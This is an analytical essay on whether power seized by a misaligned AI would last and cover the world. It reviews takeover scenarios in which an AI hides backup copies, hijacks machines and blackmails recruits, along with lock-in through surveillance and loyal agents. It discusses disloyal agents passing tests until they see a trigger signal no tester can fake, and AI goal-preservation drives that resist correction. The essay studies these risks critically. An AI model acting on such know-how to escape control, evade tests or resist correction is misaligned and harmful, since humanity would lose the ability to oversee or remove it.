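# Whether power seized by an AI would be permanent and world-scale

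## The claim and what would make it true

An AI takeover occurs when one or more AI systems seize so much power that humans can no longer correct or remove them. The AI in such scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the common reasons for taking the possibility seriously. Money, computing power and technology help with almost any goal, so an AI with goals of its own has a reason to acquire them. Future systems may outperform people in many domains and outnumber them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems have goals people would endorse. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, and calls the case for expecting the most extreme forms of AI power speculative.

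Bales notes that much of the literature argues that AI systems might seize vast power, with less attention to what would follow for humans. It is often also assumed, without examination, that the AI would hold all power over the whole planet permanently. If that assumption is false, a takeover could still kill or oppress enormous numbers of people. But unless it killed everyone, it would be in the same category as the wars and tyrannies that people have outlived, and ranking it above nearly every other disaster would require a different argument.

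### How permanence and world scale enter the argument

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, because people could recover from them. The catastrophes he includes lock in one of three outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. By this definition, a takeover that lasted three centuries and then gave way to a human recovery would not be an existential catastrophe, because it would not be permanent.

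Ord's chapter on AI, which the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints, states that an AI's seizure of power would be permanent but doesn't argue for it. Several paragraphs describe how an AI might hide thousands of backup copies on insecure computers, hijack millions more machines, steal money, recruit people by payment or blackmail, and then escalate, perhaps by improving its own intelligence or developing weapons. One short paragraph covers what comes next. Even without extinction, Ord writes, "Humanity would have permanently ceded its control over the future". He adds that how this future went would depend on how a few people had set up the system, and that a deeply flawed or dystopian future could be locked in forever. The closest he comes to giving a reason for permanence is his remark that backups would make the AI practically impossible to destroy. That is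 a reason to think the program would survive, but it could lose power and still exist, and could then try again.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists five premises in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*. The fourth is that a successful takeover is permanent, and it is the only one without a section of argument. The closest support is a passing remark that a takeover can happen only once, because an AI that controls the world can prevent other AIs from taking over. But that holds only while the first AI keeps control, and whether it would do so is the question. The remark also covers only rival AIs, leaving out breakdown, a human revolt, or a change in the AI's own goals. PauseAI does list advantages that an AI would have over people, such as speed, memory and the ability to run many copies of itself. Some of these might well help it keep power,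 but PauseAI uses them to argue that it would win power. World scale is part of the definition, since an attempt counts as successful only when the AI controls "virtually every aspect of our world".

The same gap appears in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where Grace (2022) reconstructed the standard argument from conversations and reading to look for holes in it. In her outline, superhuman AI systems with bad goals take control over the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources, and so the future is bad. The outline has no separate premise about how long the control lasts, because it describes what the AI systems seize as "the future".

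*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and that this would require surveillance, mind control and other security technologies good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging.

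In Bostrom's note, permanence is a conditional hypothesis, though his definition of a singleton makes the condition easy to forget. An AI that had beaten every army on Earth but could not suppress challengers in the next century would not be a singleton in his sense, so anyone who calls the winner of a takeover a singleton has already assumed much of the conclusion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend the step from takeover to lasting control at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that advanced AI would make institutions lasting millions of years feasible, but they don't claim that such institutions are likely.

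### What exactly would be permanent

Power seized by an AI could be permanent in three senses: the same AI, or at least the same set of values, stays in power; AIs of some kind stay in power; or humans never regain control of their collective future.

Permanence has two parts, the same AI staying in power and its goals staying the same, and either is possible without the other. An AI might hand over power to a replacement with identical goals, which would change the ruler but little else. Or the original AI might rule for a thousand years while its goals slowly shifted, until it pursued purposes it would once have fought against.

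The larger differences are between the three questions themselves. Suppose an AI kills every human with an engineered disease, then stops working ten years later because nothing is left to maintain its power stations. That AI's rule was short, and so was AI rule in general, but humans never regain control because they are extinct. *AGI and Lock-in* counts human extinction as a lock-in event for much the same reason. It defines a lock-in as a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future, and extinction settles many of these features whatever later happens to its cause.

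Suppose that humans survive and that one AI overthrows another every fifty years. No AI has lasting power, but humans never regain control, though some of their rulers may be better or worse than others. The difference between this world and one with a single immortal ruler should matter a lot to an AI deciding whether to attempt a coup, but much less to a human deciding how hard to work on preventing the first one.

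Evidence about how rulers fall therefore bears most directly on the first question. It bears on the third only if people are left who could take power and no other AI takes it first. The observation that all dictators eventually lose power is relevant, but it does not by itself show that humans would recover from a takeover.

The third question is the one that matters for Ord's definition. He expects the Earth to remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Ten thousand years of AI rule would be appallingly long, about twice the length of written history, but if humans then recovered with their prospects intact, they would have lost well under a thousandth of the habitable time they had left. They would lose all of it under a ten-year AI regime that left no survivors.

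### How much of the world

Scale also comes in degrees, the smallest being control of a region. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as precedents for a single mind gathering enormous power, and each controlled a large part of the world but never all of it. An AI could likewise take over one country while others stayed outside its control.

A regional ruler has neighbours, and they affect how long it lasts. Bostrom lists the pressures on a badly run state in a world of many states. Other states may outcompete or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology can leak in, and the example of a more flourishing society next door can inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. World scale therefore supports the case for permanence but doesn't establish it, because the internal causes of collapse would remain.

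A greater degree of control is a worldwide monopoly of force, in which the AI can defeat any armed opponent and stop anyone from building a rival power, but need not interfere in much else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic superiority, might need only enough surveillance to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength, or leaving to colonise space. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton whose subjects hardly notice it from day to day, because it only enforces a few background conditions. He also holds that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach.

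The most demanding degree is detailed direction of all activity, in which the AI decides what each factory makes and where each person lives. PauseAI's test for a successful takeover comes close to this, but the argument for permanent disempowerment requires far less. Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans might lose power: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build a decent life for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A monopoly of force could produce near-total disenfranchisement while most people went on farming, trading and raising children much as before. If no ruler, however clever, can run a planet's economy from the centre, that would count heavily against detailed direction, but it would do little to show that humans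 could get rid of an AI that didn't try to run the economy.

For world-scale control, then, the relevant bar is the monopoly of force: no actor on Earth can escape the AI or successfully oppose it.

### Putting a number on duration

On the day of a takeover, nobody outside the regime could be sure whether the regime would be permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a dictatorship that AI technology has locked in forever. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still rationally hopes for liberation. In another case, the regime will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance of someone overthrowing it.

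Greaves shows that the definition of existential catastrophe determines whether the second case still counts as one if the 1% chance of escape is realized. If the term means an actual loss of most of the future's value, a short-lived takeover was never an existential catastrophe. If it means a loss of most of the *expected* value, which is closer to the reading she prefers, the dictatorship was a catastrophe when it began, even if it later ends by luck. On this reading, the case for catastrophic risk does not require certainty that the takeover would be permanent, only a high probability that it would last a very long time.

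The basic quantity is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per year that a ruler or regime falls, given that it has lasted until then. If *h* is the same every year, a fraction 1 − *h* of regimes gets through each year, and after *t* years the surviving fraction is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *t* times. For small *h* this is very nearly

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

where *S*(*t*) is the probability of lasting at least *t* years. The mean duration is 1/*h*. The half-life, the point that a regime has even odds of reaching, is shorter, at about 0.69/*h*.

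| Risk of falling, per year | Mean duration | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 69 years | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 6,900 years | 90% | effectively zero |
| 7 in 10 million | 1.4 million years | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 69 million years | over 99.9% | 99% |

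A ruler with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year would seem permanent to its subjects. It would have even odds of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than written records go back. But it would have no realistic chance of lasting a million years. For even odds of that, the total yearly risk of collapse from all causes would have to be about 140 times smaller, or roughly 7 in 10 million.

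Each of the three questions about duration has its own hazard rate, and a simple model connects them. If AI rulers fall at a rate of *h* per year, and each time there is the same chance *q* that humans take over rather than another AI, then humans regain control at a rate of *h* × *q* per year. With *h* and *q* both at 1 in 100, the average AI ruler lasts a century, but AI rule lasts ten thousand years on average. If no humans are left, *q* is zero, and humans never regain control, however often AI rulers fall.

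Since nobody knows *h*, the chance that a regime lasts a given time should be estimated by averaging the survival probabilities under each plausible rate. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. Averaging the survival probabilities gives a regime about a 50% chance of lasting a million years. Averaging the rates instead gives about 1 in 200, which makes a million-year regime look impossible. The chance of near-permanence is therefore roughly the probability one assigns to the rate being tiny, and the exact values of the higher rates hardly affect it.

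A constant rate is also a simplification. A new ruler may be vulnerable at first and then entrench itself, as it disarms opponents and builds up defences; the risk could equally rise again later if its goals drifted or its systems decayed. When the rate varies, the total risk accumulated up to time *t* takes the place of *ht*:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

A regime has some chance of never falling only if this accumulated risk stays below a fixed ceiling forever. A declining annual risk doesn't guarantee that, because it may decline too slowly. For example, two rulers might both start with a 1% risk of falling per year. The first ruler's risk halves every fifty years. The second's drops to a half of its starting level after fifty years, a third after a hundred, a quarter after a hundred and fifty, and so on. The first has a 49% chance of never falling. The second is certain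 to fall eventually and has less than a 1% chance of lasting a million years. After fifty years the two would be nearly impossible to tell apart, because each would face a risk of half a percent a year and would have had about a 70% chance of lasting that long.

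## The argument that an AI could hold power indefinitely

For an AI ruler to have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse from all causes has to stay below one in a million. *AGI and Lock-in* is the most detailed attempt to explain how a regime could get the risk that low. The case was thin before it appeared. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because events in it might determine how things go for an enormously long time. In *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in* (2021), he admitted that his main treatment of that point was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. Parts of *AGI and Lock-in* grew out of an unfinished report by Riedel.

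Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, but not superintelligence. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that a regime could use AGI to preserve a detailed record of its goals without losing any information, and to staff itself with AI agents that keep pursuing those goals. They also argue that if the regime started with uncontested military and economic superiority, it could stop anyone from overthrowing it.

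### Preserving the goals

A dictator who wants to keep ruling after death has to leave instructions, and written instructions can't cover every case. The Bible, for example, records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create. With AGI, a regime could instead store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders how they wanted their rules applied in odd cases. When a new dilemma came up, the regime would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it. An AI ruler is already digital, so it could skip most of this and store itself.

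Stored files still pick up errors, and the standard remedy is *digital error correction*. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of the data and uses whichever value most of them share. More efficient codes exist, and a theorem about noisy channels implies that, for long enough messages, they can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while multiplying the storage needed by only a small constant.

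Computation is harder to protect than storage, because a mistake at one step feeds into the next. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how to limit these mistakes by breaking the work into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on only the most common output. Each extra piece of hardware cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor, so a computation of *w* steps needs a number of duplicates proportional only to log(*w*).

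None of this protects the regime if an earthquake destroys its data centre. To survive that, it needs copies in many places far apart, each with the information, AI systems and resources to rebuild the rest, and it has to replace any copy it loses. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy every copy at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that this part of their argument seems solid.

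### Majority voting and shared faults

The paper also suggests using a majority to make decisions. If an AI's values sometimes shifted at random, the regime could ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge independently, and do what most of them recommend.

Suppose that five copies vote on a decision, and that each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are:

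$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} (0.01)^k (0.99)^{5-k} \approx 0.00001$$

If five copies of an AI each err independently 1% of the time, a majority will be wrong about 1 time in 100,000, a thousandfold improvement on a single copy. But if the copies also share a fault that makes them all wrong together 0.1% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 1 in 1,000. The shared fault is ten times rarer than the individual errors, but it accounts for 99% of the failures because voting can't correct an error that every copy makes.

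The difference matters a lot over long periods. If a regime faced one decision a year on which a wrong majority would end its rule, its half-life would be as follows.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Half-life | Wrong majority, with shared fault | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 years | 1 in 91 | 63 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 years | 1 in 990 | 690 years |
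| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 2 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 690 years |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1.6 billion years | 1 in 1,000 | 690 years |

If the copies' errors are independent, increasing the number of copies from five to eleven extends the regime from the length of an ice age to a large part of the age of the Earth, but the extra copies add almost no time when the shared fault is included.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their error-correcting methods assume that errors are independent. They think this assumption is fair for small hardware faults but false for larger interference, such as a meteor that hits the whole computer. This seems right for hardware, since a chip failing in Norway doesn't make a chip in Chile more likely to fail. Errors of judgement are different because copies of one AI have the same training and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one copy will probably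 mislead the others, wherever they are.

They have an answer to part of this. The regime could brief each copy differently, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let the copies compare their conclusions. It could also keep some copies ignorant of most of what the others have learned, so that whatever corrupted the well-informed copies would not have reached the rest. These measures reduce the correlation that comes from shared experience, but they don't address a flaw that was in the original system before it was copied.

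An AI ruler could reduce shared flaws by using agents of several different designs, but it would then have to ensure that they all had the same goals, which is harder than copying a file. If every garrison ran the same software, they would also share any undiscovered security vulnerability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about armed threats to the regime, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world that it couldn't do in a decentralised one.

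### Keeping the agents loyal

Human rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can change sides or stop working. With AGI, a regime could automate every task it needs to survive, from commanding the army to producing energy. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the population could then no longer hurt the regime by inaction. A general strike would achieve nothing, so opponents would have to do something actively harmful, which is easier to spot.

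William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but that permanent loyalty would be significantly easier to get from AI supporters. MacAskill gives an extreme example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. He imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

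All of this assumes that the regime can align its agents, that is, give them the goals it wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this problem is unsolved, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The agents can have roughly human ability. A dominant regime can forbid misaligned systems, so its agents don't have to outperform them, and it can use methods that would be too slow in a competitive market. The agents' goals can also differ a little from the founders' goals, if the differences don't matter much in practice.

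Aligning the agents once might not be enough, though. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but an agent also has to learn about the world in order to act in it, and if its goals are tangled up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, then learning might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main remedy is to give power to agents that have learned little since their last inspection:

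- The regime resets agents frequently to a version that it has tested thoroughly.
- Where a job needs long experience, less experienced copies supervise the agent. A researcher might spend months on a problem, for example, while copies that have thought about it much less approve each new design.
- Testers put agents through simulated crises and simulated chances to betray the regime, and check what they do.

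A known weakness of such tests is that a disloyal agent could pass every simulation by behaving well until it saw a signal that no tester could fake. The signal could be the two prime factors of a sufficiently large number, which anyone can check by multiplication but nobody knows how to find in a reasonable time. To counter this, the regime could put agents under supervision whenever a plainly unprecedented input arrived, or inspect their internal computations directly.

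Directly inspecting an AI's neural network would be a huge job, but perhaps an affordable one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose, using numbers they admit are made up, that a human-level AI could come to understand 50,000 of a network's parameters in 50 days. The cost of having such an AI analyse all of its own parameters would then be within a couple of orders of magnitude of the cost of training it. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay heavily could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

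As a last resort, the regime could avoid troublesome ideas altogether. It could halt philosophy so that nobody discovered that its values were incoherent, or halt technological progress so that its stored minds never met a situation they hadn't considered in advance. This would be bleak, and depending on when progress stopped, it might leave the regime unable to escape the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. They are especially confident that a regime could remain stable on Earth for millions of years because it could do so by preventing change.

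They call the step of keeping agents faithful "somewhat less certain" than the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a regime could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more pessimistic about a closely related problem: how a government could guarantee that an AI will refuse certain tasks when the AI might help build a successor that accepts them. Each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. But steering one system is already hard, and making the result persist through many generations would presumably be harder. How far value drift and the successor problem would threaten an AI ruler is a separate, large question. The rest of the argument in *AGI and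 Lock-in* depends on solving these problems, because the surveillance and the armed forces are useful to a ruler only if the agents who run them stay loyal.

### Disasters and human opponents

Natural disasters pose little threat to an AI regime. Ord estimated the existential risk to humanity from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or roughly one in a million a year. If an AI regime were as vulnerable to natural disasters as humanity is, it would have even odds of surviving them for almost 700,000 years.

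An AI regime would probably be much less vulnerable to natural disasters than human civilization is. Biological pandemics can't infect computers, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that large impacts and eruptions become global disasters mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. A regime with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared. Computer viruses would be unlikely to evolve as biological viruses do, because error correction would eliminate almost all copying errors. Viruses that people write deliberately count as attacks by human opponents.

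Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first consider an extreme measure against human opponents, in which a loyal AI watches each person at all times. To show that a regime could afford this, they note that in 2022 anyone could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for about $10 an hour, and that together these probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. But watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's annual economic output, and the chips that existed then could have run at most a few million such watchers.

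The claim that surveillance would be cheap therefore depends on how quickly the price of computation falls. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that it has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one more decade at the slow rate, constant surveillance would still cost more than the whole world's output in 2022. At the fast rate it would cost about $2.3 trillion, or close to 2% of that output. AGI would probably also make the world much richer, so they conclude that constant surveillance would take only a small fraction of productive capacity. That seems right for a regime that has been in power for a few decades or has far fewer people to watch, but it is less obviously right in the first few years.

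A regime that wanted only a monopoly of force might need far less surveillance than that. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its citizens could give them values that made them support it. It then wouldn't need to watch them, because it would know they would never rebel.

Other AI systems would be harder to police than people. A loyal AI watching a more capable one might not understand what it was doing, so the regime might have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, perhaps by banning any AI better than its own agents. Whether an AI ruler could stay ahead of rival AIs this way is a separate dispute. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still say that their arguments about preventing disruption and preserving goals seem solid.

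They allow a few exceptions. Alien civilizations might already be stronger than the regime at first contact, though under the models they cite, the first sighting of such a civilization is billions of years away even on assumptions favorable to aliens. Usable resources will eventually run out, and some unforeseen physical event might disrupt the whole universe. These exceptions and the problems of space travel make them less confident about longer periods. Leaving aliens out, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments support at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

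### How a short reign could become a long one

People who doubt that an AI could hold power indefinitely often point out that no regime in history has come close to lasting forever. MacAskill replies in Forethought's essay that past upheaval doesn't imply future upheaval. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

MacAskill expects things to settle partly because of *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which a civilization has invented every major technology. New inventions have repeatedly upset existing powers, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. At maturity, such disruptions would end, and he expects progress to slow even before then, as fewer inventions remain. A technologically advanced regime could also forecast events better and would make fewer avoidable mistakes.

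But technological maturity would help only a regime that reached it, and the years before it would probably be the most turbulent in history. A regime that froze technology to protect its values would never reach maturity, so it would have to keep others from inventing anything dangerous for as long as it ruled. *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by arguing that a new technology can change who rules only if the contenders start out roughly equal, and that a regime with unlimited loyal agents could probably absorb almost any invention before a powerless faction could use it.

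MacAskill's other addition is *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose that the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. At each stage they only have to work out how to survive the next one, so they never need a plan for ruling a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had described much the same process, in which a ruler might do just enough to last a few decades, then spend those decades extending its expected lifespan to a few centuries. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the process to collective reflection instead of tyranny, suggesting that short periods of reflection could secure time for longer ones.

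How well this works depends on what "very likely" means and whether the odds improve from one period to the next. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have a 42% chance of surviving all 17, which is high for a ruler that began with only ten secure years. But at a steady 95% the regime would still be certain to fall eventually, for the same reason as a ruler whose yearly risk declines too slowly. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it would need its odds to keep improving. If the risk started at 5% and halved each period, the regime would have about a 90% chance of never falling.

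On this account, an AI that had just seized power would at first need only enough control to survive a decade or so, not perfect agents or a completed surveillance system. It would then need to be right repeatedly about how to extend its rule. The early periods are the shortest, so it would have the least time to correct mistakes when its regime was least secure.

### Whether the argument covers an AI takeover

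*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is mostly about a regime that people set up on purpose. Its claim about lasting for millions of years applies to an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and gave the means to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people fail to solve alignment in time, misaligned AI systems would more likely than not end up ruling the world. But they expressly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after such a takeover, so the paper doesn't show that an AI takeover would be permanent.

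Much of the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. Error correction, distant backups and power stations that don't need the sun would work as well for it as for a human government. But it is doubtful that the AI could make its agents loyal. In the original scenario, somebody has solved the alignment problem and uses the solution to build the regime's agents, whereas a misaligned AI would be in power because people hadn't solved it.

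The AI could try to avoid this problem by using only copies of itself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that copies of a human brain might come into conflict, because each copy would pursue its own happiness. Copies of an AI whose goals referred to itself could conflict for the same reason, while copies of an AI whose goals concerned only the state of the world would not. Nobody knows which kind of AI would take over. An AI that wanted agents more capable than itself would have to solve alignment properly, though if it were dominant it would have plenty of time to do so.

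Another gap in the argument is that it assumes the AI would be dominant once it had won the takeover. An AI that had defeated the world's governments might still have rivals, a wrecked economy or a need for human workers. Escape velocity narrows this gap, since the AI would have to be dominant for only the first few periods, but that early dominance still needs to be demonstrated.

Even where the argument applies, it concerns whether a stable regime is feasible, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say only a little about how likely one is. One of their considerations is that if each year carries some fixed chance of entering a stable state, civilization will enter one sooner or later. This is a good reason to expect that some regime will eventually be stable, but not that it will be the regime of the first AI to seize power. If early AI rulers tended to fall, the stable regime might belong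 to a different AI or to humans, if any survived.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure of the claim that a regime could keep its agents' goals from changing. That claim also matters least for whether humans would regain control, because even if the goals drifted, humans would stay out of power as long as the agents kept cooperating with one another and kept people from arming themselves.

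## Whether an AI ruler could keep its own values and its successors loyal

An AI ruler would probably want to keep the goals it had when it took power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless someone deliberately counteracts this. An agent can expect to achieve more of what it wants if its future self still wants the same thing. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

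An AI might compromise its values in some cases. A system with very little money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An AI in secure control of the world would have little reason to make such bargains, but one that was losing a war might make them.

An AI ruler that wants to keep its goals might still fail to do so. A monk can take his vows sincerely at twenty and lose his faith at forty. An AI ruler might also want to replace itself with a smarter system, and that successor might not share its goals.

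### When an agent would choose to keep its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. In their model, an agent can rewrite itself at any step. Along with each action, it picks the decision rule or the *utility function* (a numerical score for outcomes) that it will use from then on. A *realistic* agent values an action at time *t* like this:

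$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the score that the agent's present utility function gives to what happens next. The other term covers everything later, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent scores this with its present utility function too, but it predicts its later behavior from π<sub>t+1</sub>, the decision rule it would have after the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent like this makes only harmless changes to itself. Small alterations to the formula produce very different agents.

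| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its later behavior from | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The decision rule it will have after the change | Keeps its goals |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present decision rule | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident |
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Either | Rewrites its goals so that every outcome gets the top score |

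Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it give itself the top score whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug at once, but a realistic agent would leave it alone, because using it would leave its future self with nothing to gain from winning, and that future self would play badly.

A hedonistic AI that seized power would therefore lose its original goals quickly, but it might go on ruling. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could come to care only about surviving to enjoy its top score, which would make it hard to stop. It could also become indifferent to being switched off.

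Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem drops that condition, so it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options. But it still assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action will alter it, so it covers only changes the agent makes knowingly. Those are probably the least dangerous changes for an AI ruler.

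### How goals could change anyway

Learning could change an AI ruler's goals against its wishes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that human goals change with hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Evolution probably left people with changeable goals because these helped their ancestors reproduce, and an AI whose makers understood its training might lack most of these weaknesses. But it would still have to learn, and learning could alter its goals if they were mixed in with the rest of its thinking.

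It can also be hard to say which changes count as drift. Suppose an AI set out to protect human health, and after a century of study it begins to treat ageing as a disease. It may have learned something, or its values may have changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest some warning signs of drift. The AI's new wishes might plainly contradict values it once stated clearly, or a less informed copy might reject them after hearing a fair summary. Its conclusions might also depend on the order in which it encountered the arguments.

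A harder case is a change in the concepts used to define the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. It can't plan how to achieve its goal until it decides what the goal now means.

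De Blanc tried to automate that decision. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program looks for a translation between the two models that makes each one's predictions match the other's as closely as possible. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

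That goal was easy to translate because the end of a corridor is still an end when the corridor gets longer. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle square a score of about 0.5, because that square matches half to the old second square and half to the old third. The agent would then have partly valued a square that its original goal never covered. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally practical for large models. An AI ruler whose goals mentioned "humans", "property" or "myself" would have far more to translate than this agent did.

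Finally, an AI's values could change when it is redesigned to be more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips. It earned rewards during training by bending metal, so it came to value bending metal rather than paper clips as such. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. It does better by the original reward, but it is a disaster by the first AI's values because it doesn't share the goal of bending metal.

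Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and they have produced it in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

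An AI can't pass its values to a successor simply by giving it the same reward, because the reward isn't what the AI values. It would have to find its learned goals in its own network and transfer those, which Salib argues is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI avoids the problem of messy learned goals by working from formal proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it builds successors that share its goals and build further successors, like identical tiles spreading over a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if the agents all use the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true.

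Call the axioms and rules of proof *T*. The agent acts only when it can prove in *T* that an action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

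Step 2 is where this fails. It seems obvious, but the agent has to prove it inside *T*, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents that. Writing □*X* for "*T* proves *X*", the theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \rightarrow X), \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

*T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true" only when it can already prove *X*. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. For example, if *X* is "0 = 1", which is false, the quoted statement amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, meaning that *T* is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

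The agent could get around the theorem by proving in advance that each of the successor's actions was safe, but it doesn't know what those actions will be, because it is building a smarter successor to think of things it can't. The agent can prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor uses a weaker system than *T*, but the successor then faces the same problem and has to build something weaker still. An AI that insisted on proof would therefore produce a line of successors, each able to prove less than the one before.

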